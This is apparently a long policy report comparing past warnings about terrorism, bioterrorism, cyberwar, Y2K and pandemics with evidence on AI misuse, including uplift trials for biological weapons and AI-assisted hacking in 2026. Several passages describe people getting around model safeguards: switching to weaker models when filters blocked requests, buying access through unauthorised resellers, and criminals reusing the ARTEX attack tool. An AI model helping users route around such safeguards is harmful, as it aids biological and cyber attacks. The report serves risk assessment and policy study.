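An average of past losses can leave out a catastrophe that has not yet happened, so this estimate assumes that without any security the country would suffer one London-size attack every year and one attack the size of September 11 every twenty years. The expected loss would be $15 billion a year, with $5 billion from the London-size attacks and $10 billion from the larger ones. The new spending would prevent 45% of that loss, about $6.8 billion, or 9% of what the spending cost. On those assumptions, the United States overspent by about $68 billion a year.

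Including nuclear terrorism could reverse the result. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in 2004 that on the path the country was following, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. That implies a chance of about 7% a year. If an attack caused a loss of $5 trillion, the new spending would have been worth about $150 billion a year, twice its cost. Mueller thinks the chance is vanishingly small. The disagreement depends mostly on the annual probability of an attack, and the $75 billion breaks even at about 3.3%. The ten years passed without such an attack, but that alone can't refute a forecast of a little over 50%.

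Mueller and Stewart's better reply is that someone who fears a nuclear bomb should pay to track and secure nuclear material, since guards and airport scanners would do little to stop a bomb. The assumption that the new spending removed 45% of the nuclear risk is therefore much too high.

A terrorist attack can also lead to a war. If another September 11 would provoke another $8 trillion of fighting, then by the same formula the security spending would break even if one such attack would happen about every fifty years without any security. This may be the strongest case for the spending. Mueller and Stewart answer that the country could save far more by not overreacting. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Canada's loss was similar to America's on September 11 in proportion to population, and it did not go to war. After 2001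 the United States paid for both extra security and wars. Still, a government that doubts its successors would show restraint has some reason to pay for prevention.

Fear also has economic costs, because frightened people travel and spend less. The calculation already includes much of this, since deaths and physical damage account for only about $50 billion of the $200 billion loss from September 11, and most of the rest is lost economic activity. Not all attacks cause widespread fear, and Mueller and Stewart found little after the Fort Hood shooting. They think officials should weigh risks neutrally even when the public does not. But fear is itself a harm, and a democracy may reasonably decide to spend money to reduce it.

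Some of the money had other uses, such as patrolling the border. Mueller and Stewart replied that they had counted only the increase since 2001, and that fear of terrorism had driven that increase. Even if half of it had nothing to do with terrorism, the rest would still have to prevent about one Times Square-style bombing a day to justify its cost.

### Five kinds of probability neglect

Mueller and Stewart found five forms of probability neglect, a term they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in homeland security policy:

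1. Focusing on the worst case. Officials talked about a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, although most of the money went on much smaller dangers, such as bombs made by amateurs.
2. Adding likelihood to consequences. Multiplying them, as risk analysts normally do, gives a target that nobody will attack a risk of zero.
3. Ranking risks without measuring them. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack. It is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, but that does not show that either danger is worth much money.
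4. Exaggerating the importance of targets. Nearly half of federal homeland security spending went on protecting "critical infrastructure" and "key resources", and losing many of these would have caused only minor inconvenience.
5. Exaggerating the terrorists. A 2009 DHS plan called them "relentless" and "patient", and Michael Chertoff, who ran DHS from 2005 to 2009, called the struggle against terrorism "existential". The authors of case studies of people arrested in the United States more often used words such as "incompetent" and "gullible".

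The criticism of adding the scores is serious but needs some qualification. The scale had 20 points for threat and 80 for vulnerability and consequences together. If one city scores 0 for threat and 70 for the rest, and another scores 20 and 40, adding puts the first city ahead, 70 to 60, although nobody is expected to attack it. Multiplying puts the second city ahead, 800 to 0.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did add the scores in 2004 and 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007), but from 2006 it described risk as a product. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also called risk a product in *DHS Improved its Risk-Based Grant Programs' Allocation and Management Methods* (2008). But DHS's *FY 2007 Homeland Security Grant Program* describes a 100-point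 scale split 20 to 80. That split would make little sense if risk were a simple product, because multiplying every city's scores by the same constants doesn't change their ranking. So Mueller and Stewart may well be right that DHS added the scores in 2007, although the documents conflict.

The scale only helped to divide grants among states and cities, about $1.7 billion in 2007. Politics also influenced the division. Congress required DHS to distribute 40% of the money in fixed minimum shares, and in 2004 Wyoming received $28.34 per resident and New York $4.10. DHS planned to study how much the grants reduced risk, but in 2007 it still had no method.

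Giving threat a low weight can also be a sensible precaution. Officials cut the weight from 20% to 10% in some grant programmes to avoid relying too heavily on guesses about what terrorists would do next. In *DHS Risk-Based Grant Methodology Is Reasonable* (2008), the Government Accountability Office accepted the general method but criticised the way it measured vulnerability.

### The National Research Council's verdict

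At the request of Congress, a US National Research Council committee examined six models and processes that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used to analyze risk. Its report, *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), judged the models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. It found none of the other methods good enough to support the department's decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable. DHS had also documented many of them poorly. The committee advised placing only low confidence in most of the department's risk analyses until the department improved.

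The committee did not say that the department had spent too much. It said that DHS had no reliable way to know.

Some of the National Research Council's criticisms also apply to Mueller and Stewart. The committee warned against simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences for terrorism, because attackers respond to defences. Suppose a city installs barriers that cut the chance of a successful attack on a stadium from 80% to 20%. The stadium's calculated risk falls by three quarters, but if the attackers move to an unprotected market, the city may be no safer. Mueller and Stewart apply their formula to the whole country, so such moves do not invalidate it, but they make the 45% much harder to estimate.

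The National Research Council also concluded that nobody could sensibly combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk, though it thought qualitative comparisons could help. The comparison with bathtubs is therefore useful for perspective, but it can't settle how much to spend, especially since terrorists adapt to safety measures.

More elaborate models did not solve the problem. In 2012 researchers at RAND evaluated a tool that DHS had commissioned to assess terrorist threats to air travel. They found that it needed thousands of inputs, many of which nobody could estimate precisely, and that it could produce completely wrong results.

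### Which measures were worth the money

A total of $75 billion can hide both good and bad measures. Mueller and Stewart found that the FBI's counterterrorism work, at about $3 billion a year, might be worth its cost. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would need to face only one attack on the scale of September 11 every sixty years:

$3 billion ÷ ($200 billion × 0.9) ≈ 0.017 attacks a year, or 1 in 60 years.

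They also judged reinforced cockpit doors cost-effective. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but seemed to add almost no safety beyond what cheaper measures provided. Protecting an ordinary office building would usually be worth the cost only if an attack on it were about a thousand times more likely than it was.

The government could have done many of these calculations itself. Its auditors said a cost-benefit study of the body scanners was important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign of one. The auditors also asked for a study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it would burden the agency too much. In 2017 the Cato Institute was still calling for extensive evaluation of counterterrorism spending.

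Cutting weak measures has sometimes been easier than officials expected. The United States has let passengers carry short scissors on flights since 2005, and in the early 2010s it began letting many travellers keep their shoes on at security. Mueller and Stewart found little public opposition to either change. Relative to their size, Britain, Canada and Australia spent less than half as much as the United States on homeland security, and their politicians did not seem to suffer for it.

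## How did earlier warnings about bioterrorism, cyberwar and pandemics turn out?

American officials warned about biological and cyber attacks long before people thought AI would make them easier. Enough time has passed to compare those warnings with what happened. Pandemics belong in the comparison too, because experts warned about them for years and governments did much less in response.

### Bioterrorism forecasts and the anthrax letters

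In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had also tried to use biological agents, including anthrax, between 1993 and 1995. Lawson points out that American officials remained preoccupied with biological terrorism even though those attempts failed.

In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. Forecasters had been right that a biological attack was possible, but they had mostly worried about foreign terrorists and mass casualties. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist with decades of training who worked at an Army biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific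 evidence alone could not prove that he was the sender.

In 2008 a commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon (Adalja 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). The closest thing to such an attack in those years came in 2013, when people mailed a few letters containing the poison ricin to American politicians and nobody died.

### What the biodefence money bought

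The United States budgeted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014, according to *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013). Only $13.9 billion of that, about 18%, went to programmes that had no other purpose. The rest also paid for hospital preparedness, basic research on infectious disease and the like, so quoting the full $79 billion as the price of a bioterrorism scare overstates it several times over.

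BioWatch, which President Bush announced in 2003, is a network of air samplers whose only purpose is to detect a biological attack on an American city. Staff collect the samples by hand and take them to a laboratory, and results take 12 to 36 hours. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) counted 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, none of them caused by an attack. Most came from a harmless, naturally occurring relative of a dangerous bacterium. Nobody had had a reason to look for this relative before BioWatch. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the alarms led to tense deliberations among officials about how to respond. The alarms stopped after the programme adopted better laboratory tests in 2011 and 2012, though GAO did not establish that the new tests were the reason.

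GAO's more serious finding was that nobody knew whether BioWatch would detect a real attack. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never set a performance standard for checking this. The system is also hard to test because nobody can release a live pathogen over a city.

BioWatch cost nearly $87 million in 2015. If its warning saved 1,000 lives in a large attack, the benefit would be $7 billion at the $7 million per life that DHS's own study recommended, and the network would break even with one such attack every 80 years. It may be reasonable to insure against a risk of that size. If the samplers missed half of such attacks, one would have to occur every 40 years for the network to break even, and more often still if officials hesitated after so many false alarms. DHS did not have the data to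 determine which of these estimates was right.

In 2012 GAO reported that an automated version of BioWatch would cost an estimated $5.8 billion up to 2028, nearly all of it still unspent. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) cancelled that version in April 2014, after difficulties in testing and an analysis that found the benefits too small for the cost. It abandoned another upgrade in 2018 and has since delayed a replacement. According to a 2026 DHS grant notice, the original network still runs in more than 30 metropolitan areas.

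Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, has a better record. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches, so the government promised to buy the products if they succeeded. The first contract, worth about $880 million, went to a small company, VaxGen, for a new anthrax vaccine. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) found that officials had awarded it too early and had demanded 25 million doses in two years, which would have been unrealistic even for a large manufacturer. The government cancelled the contract in 2006. VaxGen received only $1.5 million under it, because BioShield mostly paid for results. However, CBS News' *Millions Wasted On Anthrax Vaccine Search?* reported that another agency had already awarded the company $100 million for the same project.

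By 2014 the government had committed $3.3 billion to twelve products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* notes that the government still had nothing against many of the agents it considered most dangerous. GAO warned that the government could lose more than $100 million a year as its older anthrax vaccine expired. In 2008 the military, which uses a lot of that vaccine, agreed to share a single inventory so that the oldest doses were used first.

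Some preparations for bioterrorism later helped in disease outbreaks. BioShield paid $652 million for 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine meant for people who could not safely take the older one. The vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease, and American health workers gave more than a million doses when mpox spread in 2022. By then most of the doses from the original contract had expired, and clinics ran short at first. The 2004 BioShield law also let the government authorise unapproved medical products in an emergency. Officials did so in the 2009 flu pandemic, and again in December 2020 for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna made one of those vaccines. The Pentagon's research agency had awarded the company up to $25 million in 2013 for work on the same kind of technology, but Moderna also had private investors and might have developed the vaccine without the Pentagon's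 money.

### Why biological weapons were harder to make than analysts expected

Many analysts expected more attacks because they believed that biology was getting easier. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (2009), a typical example, predicted that automation and other new techniques would help terrorists overcome the remaining technical hurdles. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) called this view the "dominant narrative" among policymakers and identified five myths in it.

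The best-known critics are Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Both emphasise tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that people need some of it even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual.

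Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers in Russia sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them. It took five years to achieve production. Some of the knowledge was spread across the team, so it tended to disappear when the team split up. She thinks secret groups have particular trouble building up such knowledge because they cannot easily learn from others.

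Tacit knowledge may also explain why Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with sarin and failed with anthrax. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites a study of the cult suggesting that a chemist can accomplish more using written documents than a biologist can. Other scholars reply that tacit knowledge matters in every science.

The argument has limits. The Soviet Union did eventually make hundreds of tons of anthrax, so a lack of skill delays a patient state but does not stop it. The evidence also comes largely from programmes to build weapons on a military scale, and an attack like the 2001 anthrax letters requires much less. Lynn Eden, introducing a set of reviews of the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, asked whether its claims would still hold after CRISPR, a gene-editing method that arrived when the book was nearly finished. People now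 ask whether the claims will hold after advances in AI.

Even so, the critics' account fits the record better than the forecasts do. Novices failed or never tried, and the one attack that killed Americans was probably the work of an expert. If skill is the main barrier, the government should pay close attention to who has it. The biodefence boom increased the number of people trained to handle dangerous pathogens.

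### "Electronic Pearl Harbor"

In 1991 Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Officials have repeated the comparison ever since, including Defense Secretary Leon Panetta in 2012. It suggests a single surprise attack that shuts down a country's power, transport or banks and kills people.

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) examined the evidence behind warnings about cyberwar and found little that the public could verify. One of its main examples is an influential 2008 report in which a commission of politicians, security consultants and former officials wrote that the United States was losing a battle in cyberspace. As evidence, the report listed cases of spying on government computers and noted that outsiders "probed" Defense Department machines hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared a probe to trying a doorknob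 to see whether it is locked. Any amateur can do it, and the number of attempts doesn't show how many people got in.

Brito and Watkins also saw a parallel with Iraq, where officials had used one phrase, "weapons of mass destruction", for nuclear bombs and for far less destructive chemical and biological weapons. "Cyberattack" can mislead similarly, since people use it for both a stolen password and a national blackout. Brito and Watkins accepted that criminals and hostile states were a real danger, but they feared that a "cyber-industrial complex" of contractors would drum up demand for its own services. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* argued that the subject deserved debate but that their conclusions were wrong.

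Nothing resembling Pearl Harbor has happened. The best-known attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in December 2015, left about 225,000 customers without electricity for a few hours. But the ordinary harm has been very large:

- **Espionage.** In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people.
- **Ransomware.** This is software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2017 an outbreak called WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In 2021 another attack led the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline on the US east coast to shut it for several days.
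- **Sabotage that spread.** In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malware called NotPetya, which then spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.
- **Fraud.** Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024.

Warnings about cyberwar were right that computer networks were badly defended, but wrong about what attackers would do with them. Most attackers wanted money or information, and a blackout provides neither. This affects which defences are worth buying. Two months before the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, so the affected hospitals mainly needed up-to-date software. By then the Obama administration had asked Congress for about $19 billion for one year of federal cybersecurity. Some earlier security spending made matters worse, because WannaCry and NotPetya both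 spread with the help of a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret.

A defender of the old warnings could answer that no cyber Pearl Harbor happened because governments and companies had prepared for one. This is hard to test, but people made the same argument about an earlier computer problem, for which there is more evidence.

### The year 2000 problem and the preparedness paradox

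In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. Decades later, programmers realised that many systems might read the year 2000 as 1900. In February 1999 *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called the problem a "worldwide collective crisis". American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while.

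January 1, 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K repairs worked or the warnings were exaggerated, but many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending was necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, likewise credited the repairs with averting serious disruption. Both bodies had helped to lead the effort they were judging. The most useful evidence in the committee's report is less favorable to that effort, since some countries that had started their repairs very late also had few failures. The committee found this "somewhat surprising".

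Those countries are the closest thing to a control group, but an imperfect one. They depended less on computers and could borrow methods and software tools that American engineers had developed. Some postponed the problem by turning their computers' clocks back, and many had staff standing by to run things by hand.

In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts, to fail when 2000 arrived. Tests late in 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. The warning about chips was badly overstated, but many of the faults in ordinary business software were real. Some of the $100 billion was probably unnecessary, but nobody knows how much.

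The work also gave organisations an accurate list of the computer systems they owned, which they had often lacked. The committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, as its charter required.

### Pandemics

Warnings about pandemics were based on a longer record, which included influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. In September 2019, about three months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people.

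Some warnings had also been false alarms. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and stopped when some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder. The 2009 pandemic was milder than many officials had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating it. Governments that reacted slowly to Covid-19 in early 2020 had some experience of experts being too alarmed.

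American officials had also let earlier preparations lapse. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, describes how a $2.9 billion American bioterrorism bill in January 2002 paid for new equipment, staff and networks, but the surge in laboratory spending was brief. Other preparedness funding also fell. According to Sell and Watson's figures, the 2014 budget proposed 30% less for state and local preparedness than the government had spent in 2002, and 46% less for preparing hospitals than in 2006. Officials never replaced most of the masks they handed out from the national stockpile in 2009, and hospitals ran short in 2020.

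WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund put the lost economic output at $13.8 trillion by 2024. The World Bank had estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimal standards would cost at most $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Suppose the higher cost continued indefinitely. The number of pandemics as costly as COVID-19 that would justify it is

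$3.4 billion ÷ ($13.8 trillion × 0.2) ≈ 0.0012 a year, or about one every 800 years.

The 20% is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, one such pandemic every 80 years would be enough to justify more spending. By the same calculation that made American counterterrorism spending look excessive, the world spent far too little on pandemic preparedness.

More money would not have guaranteed a good response. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' preparations, placed the United States first and Britain second, and both later had high death rates from COVID-19. The United States spent almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports no known attempt to measure how much that spending reduced the risk.

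### What the better warnings had in common

| Warning | Had it happened before? | Could outsiders check it? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, from published disease records | Severity, in 1976 and 2009 |
| Year 2000 problem | No, but engineers could reproduce the fault | Yes, by testing systems | Number of faulty chips |
| Bioterrorism | Rarely, and on a small scale | Only in part | How easily novices could do it |
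| Cyberwar | Spying and crime had, a national disaster had not | Only in part | What attackers wanted |

Experts could support their warnings about pandemics and the year 2000 computer bug with evidence. A historian could count past pandemics, and a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. The weaker warnings moved quickly from the claim that an attack was possible to the claim that it was likely, usually without addressing who would want to carry it out or whether those people had the skill.

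A warning can be sound without a history of similar events, though. Nobody had flown hijacked airliners into skyscrapers before September 2001. When a danger has no precedent, the closest substitute for past evidence is to test the separate steps, as engineers did with the chips in 1999. A government can also favour measures that would be useful even if the warning proved wrong. Flexible vaccine technology and well-staffed hospitals helped against diseases that no terrorist had spread, whereas a BioWatch sampler does almost nothing unless somebody attacks.

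Four cases are too few to show how often such warnings come true. Even if two are generously counted as correct, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 93%. The cases are also not a random sample. People remember these warnings because they were famous or because a disaster followed, and hardly anyone keeps a list of warnings that did not come true.

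## How strong is the evidence that AI misuse could be catastrophic?

Nobody has yet caused a mass disaster by misusing AI, so warnings rely on three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Observed harm is damage that people have already done with AI. Measured capability is what a model, or a person using one, can do in a test. Forecast harm is an estimate of future damage. For example, a locksmith who finds that a new tool opens a common lock in ten seconds has measured a capability. There is no observed harm until a burglar uses the tool, and a claim about next year's burglaries is a forecast that also depends on how many burglars buy one.

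Almost all the evidence on biological weapons comes from measurements of AI capabilities. Cyberattacks have caused plenty of observed harm, but people disagree about how much of it AI caused and how much worse it could get.

### Plans on paper

In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave small groups of students without scientific training an hour with several chatbots. The chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens and offered advice on obtaining them. The researchers warned that such pathogens would become widely accessible. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the study had no comparison group using only the internet.

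The later studies in the table below compared people who could use only the internet with people who could also use an AI model. Most participants wrote plans or answered questions about biological threats, and experts graded their work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer.

| Study | People tested | Model | Result with AI |
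|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45, in 15 teams, with mixed experience | Two unnamed models | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | GPT-4 | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Claude Opus 4 | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Several models from 2025 | 4.16 times as accurate |
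| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Claude Mythos Preview | Average score of 0.64 against 0.37 |

RAND's January 2024 study became the best-known evidence that chatbots add little to a person's ability to plan a biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the p-value for the difference between teams with and without a chatbot as 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. But RAND's teams used public versions that sometimes refused to answer, and a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals.

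After the Opus 4 trial in 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make known weapons. It released Opus 4 that May with filters that block dangerous biology questions and tighter security against theft. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new model in July. By 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the company thought that model had probably crossed its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Unlike the threshold, which describes a capability, "very low" is a forecast, and readers could take it to mean quite different probabilities.

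The ratios in the table can also mislead. Mythos Preview raised scores by a factor of 1.7, less than the 2.5 for Opus 4, an older and weaker model, probably because the Mythos trial used trained biologists, whose unaided scores are higher. A higher score also doesn't mean a working plan, and graders in the Mythos trial judged that even the best plan was not fully viable. In the computer study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they did worse than the models did alone.

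How dangerous a model appears can depend on what it is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, which asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's new model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Experts scored each plan on fourteen requirements for success. This is a sensible way for a company to measure how much help releasing Beam would add to what existing models already provide. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

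### Novices at the laboratory bench

None of these people did any laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic tested eight people in a laboratory and found no evidence of uplift, and the Los Alamos pilot had only ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The others had the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. Together, the tasks resembled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was harmless and is used in gene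 therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose.

The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of succeeding at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely.

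A gain of 1.4 per task could matter more than it sounds if it compounded. Over three independent tasks it would come to

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9.

The pooled estimate for completing the three core tasks was only 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. A likely reason is that the tasks are not independent, since a careful, patient student tends to pass all of them with or without AI.

The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a large effect because far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The participants' task was easier than a real attack in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their materials. But they had only eight weeks of part-time work, while an attacker could take years.

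Before seeing the trial's results, experts and forecasters with strong track records expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. They overestimated the novices and expected AI to help much more than it did.

### Why high test scores helped novices so little

METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8% of such questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists. It is not obvious how a beginner with an assistant this good could do no better than a beginner with YouTube.

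Experts write the questions in these tests, so the model receives a clear problem in technical language. A beginner often does not know what has gone wrong or what to ask, and may not recognise a bad answer. People also learn some skills by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A model can judge a photograph of a dish of cells, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one. Those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so the problem was not simply that people used the models too little.

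Some of the trouble came from the models. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested the wrong materials for the DNA task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found that wrong advice was frequent. If bad advice held novices back, and not just a lack of manual skill, newer models could help. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than the ones in the trial, but it would take another trial to find out whether novices can turn the better advice into results.

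The sceptics' main argument, that people learn laboratory skill only by practice, has also been challenged. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic skills. Experienced scientists can easily forget how hard a skill was to learn, and the novices in the trial found the DNA and virus tasks harder than experts had predicted. But they found growing cells much easier than predicted. More than half of the people without AI managed it, although experts had assumed that beginners would need a teacher beside them.

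Robots may eventually reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. An attacker would still need access to a robot, and joining DNA is only one of many steps. Because the skill barrier depends on what machines cannot do, it should still be checked regularly.

### People who already have the skills

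In June 2026, Denmark's national biosecurity centre published its first assessment of man-made biological threats since 2020. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) summarises the assessment's conclusions about AI. The centre thinks AI gives a limited advantage to people without professional training, because chatbots make mistakes that only a trained person would notice. It considers the advantage significant for competent scientists, especially in developing new weapons. AI built into specialised research tools can help predict what a genetic change will do before anyone makes it. The centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses.

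Sørensen adds that developers test novices mainly because novices are easy to test. A trained scientist asks a hundred ordinary questions without mentioning a weapon, so a filter designed to detect bad intentions has nothing to detect. Sørensen is a blogger with strong views on filters, but Anthropic's experience with its customers supports her point.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. Anthropic believes that no other company has published evidence of this kind. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude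 Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. Two cases concerned toxins, and the filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Closing accounts also had limited effect, since one operator returned within days of a ban.

Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. They are examples of observed use, and nobody has publicly documented a biological attack involving AI. Outsiders cannot check the cases because Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and pathogens. The company also has a commercial interest in keeping resellers off its service.

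Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cites recent work in which skilled scientists used AI to produce new viruses, and wants governments to build layers of defence before the danger becomes undeniable. That work is weak evidence of what novices could do with AI. It is a reason for concern about trained people, but nobody has run a controlled laboratory trial to measure how much AI helps them.

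### What hackers did with AI in 2026

Evidence about cyberattacks comes from victims and investigators as well as tests. In spring 2026, Britain was dealing with four nationally significant cyber incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Hostile governments were behind most of them.

In November the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of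 them.

The FBI followed on December 5 with a public notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It warned that since at least October attackers had used AI agents against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The title sounds more alarming than it should because, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, an executive order from President Trump led the FBI to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some signs of the attacks are crude, and attackers using a tool called ARTEX sometimes leave the word "artex" in their traffic.

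ARTEX came out in July as a free tool for companies to test their own defences, and criminals were misusing it within weeks. GitHub, which hosted it, removed it on October 8. By late November researchers had found 8,427 control panels for the tool exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some of these belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers, but removing the tool from one site clearly did not stop it from spreading.

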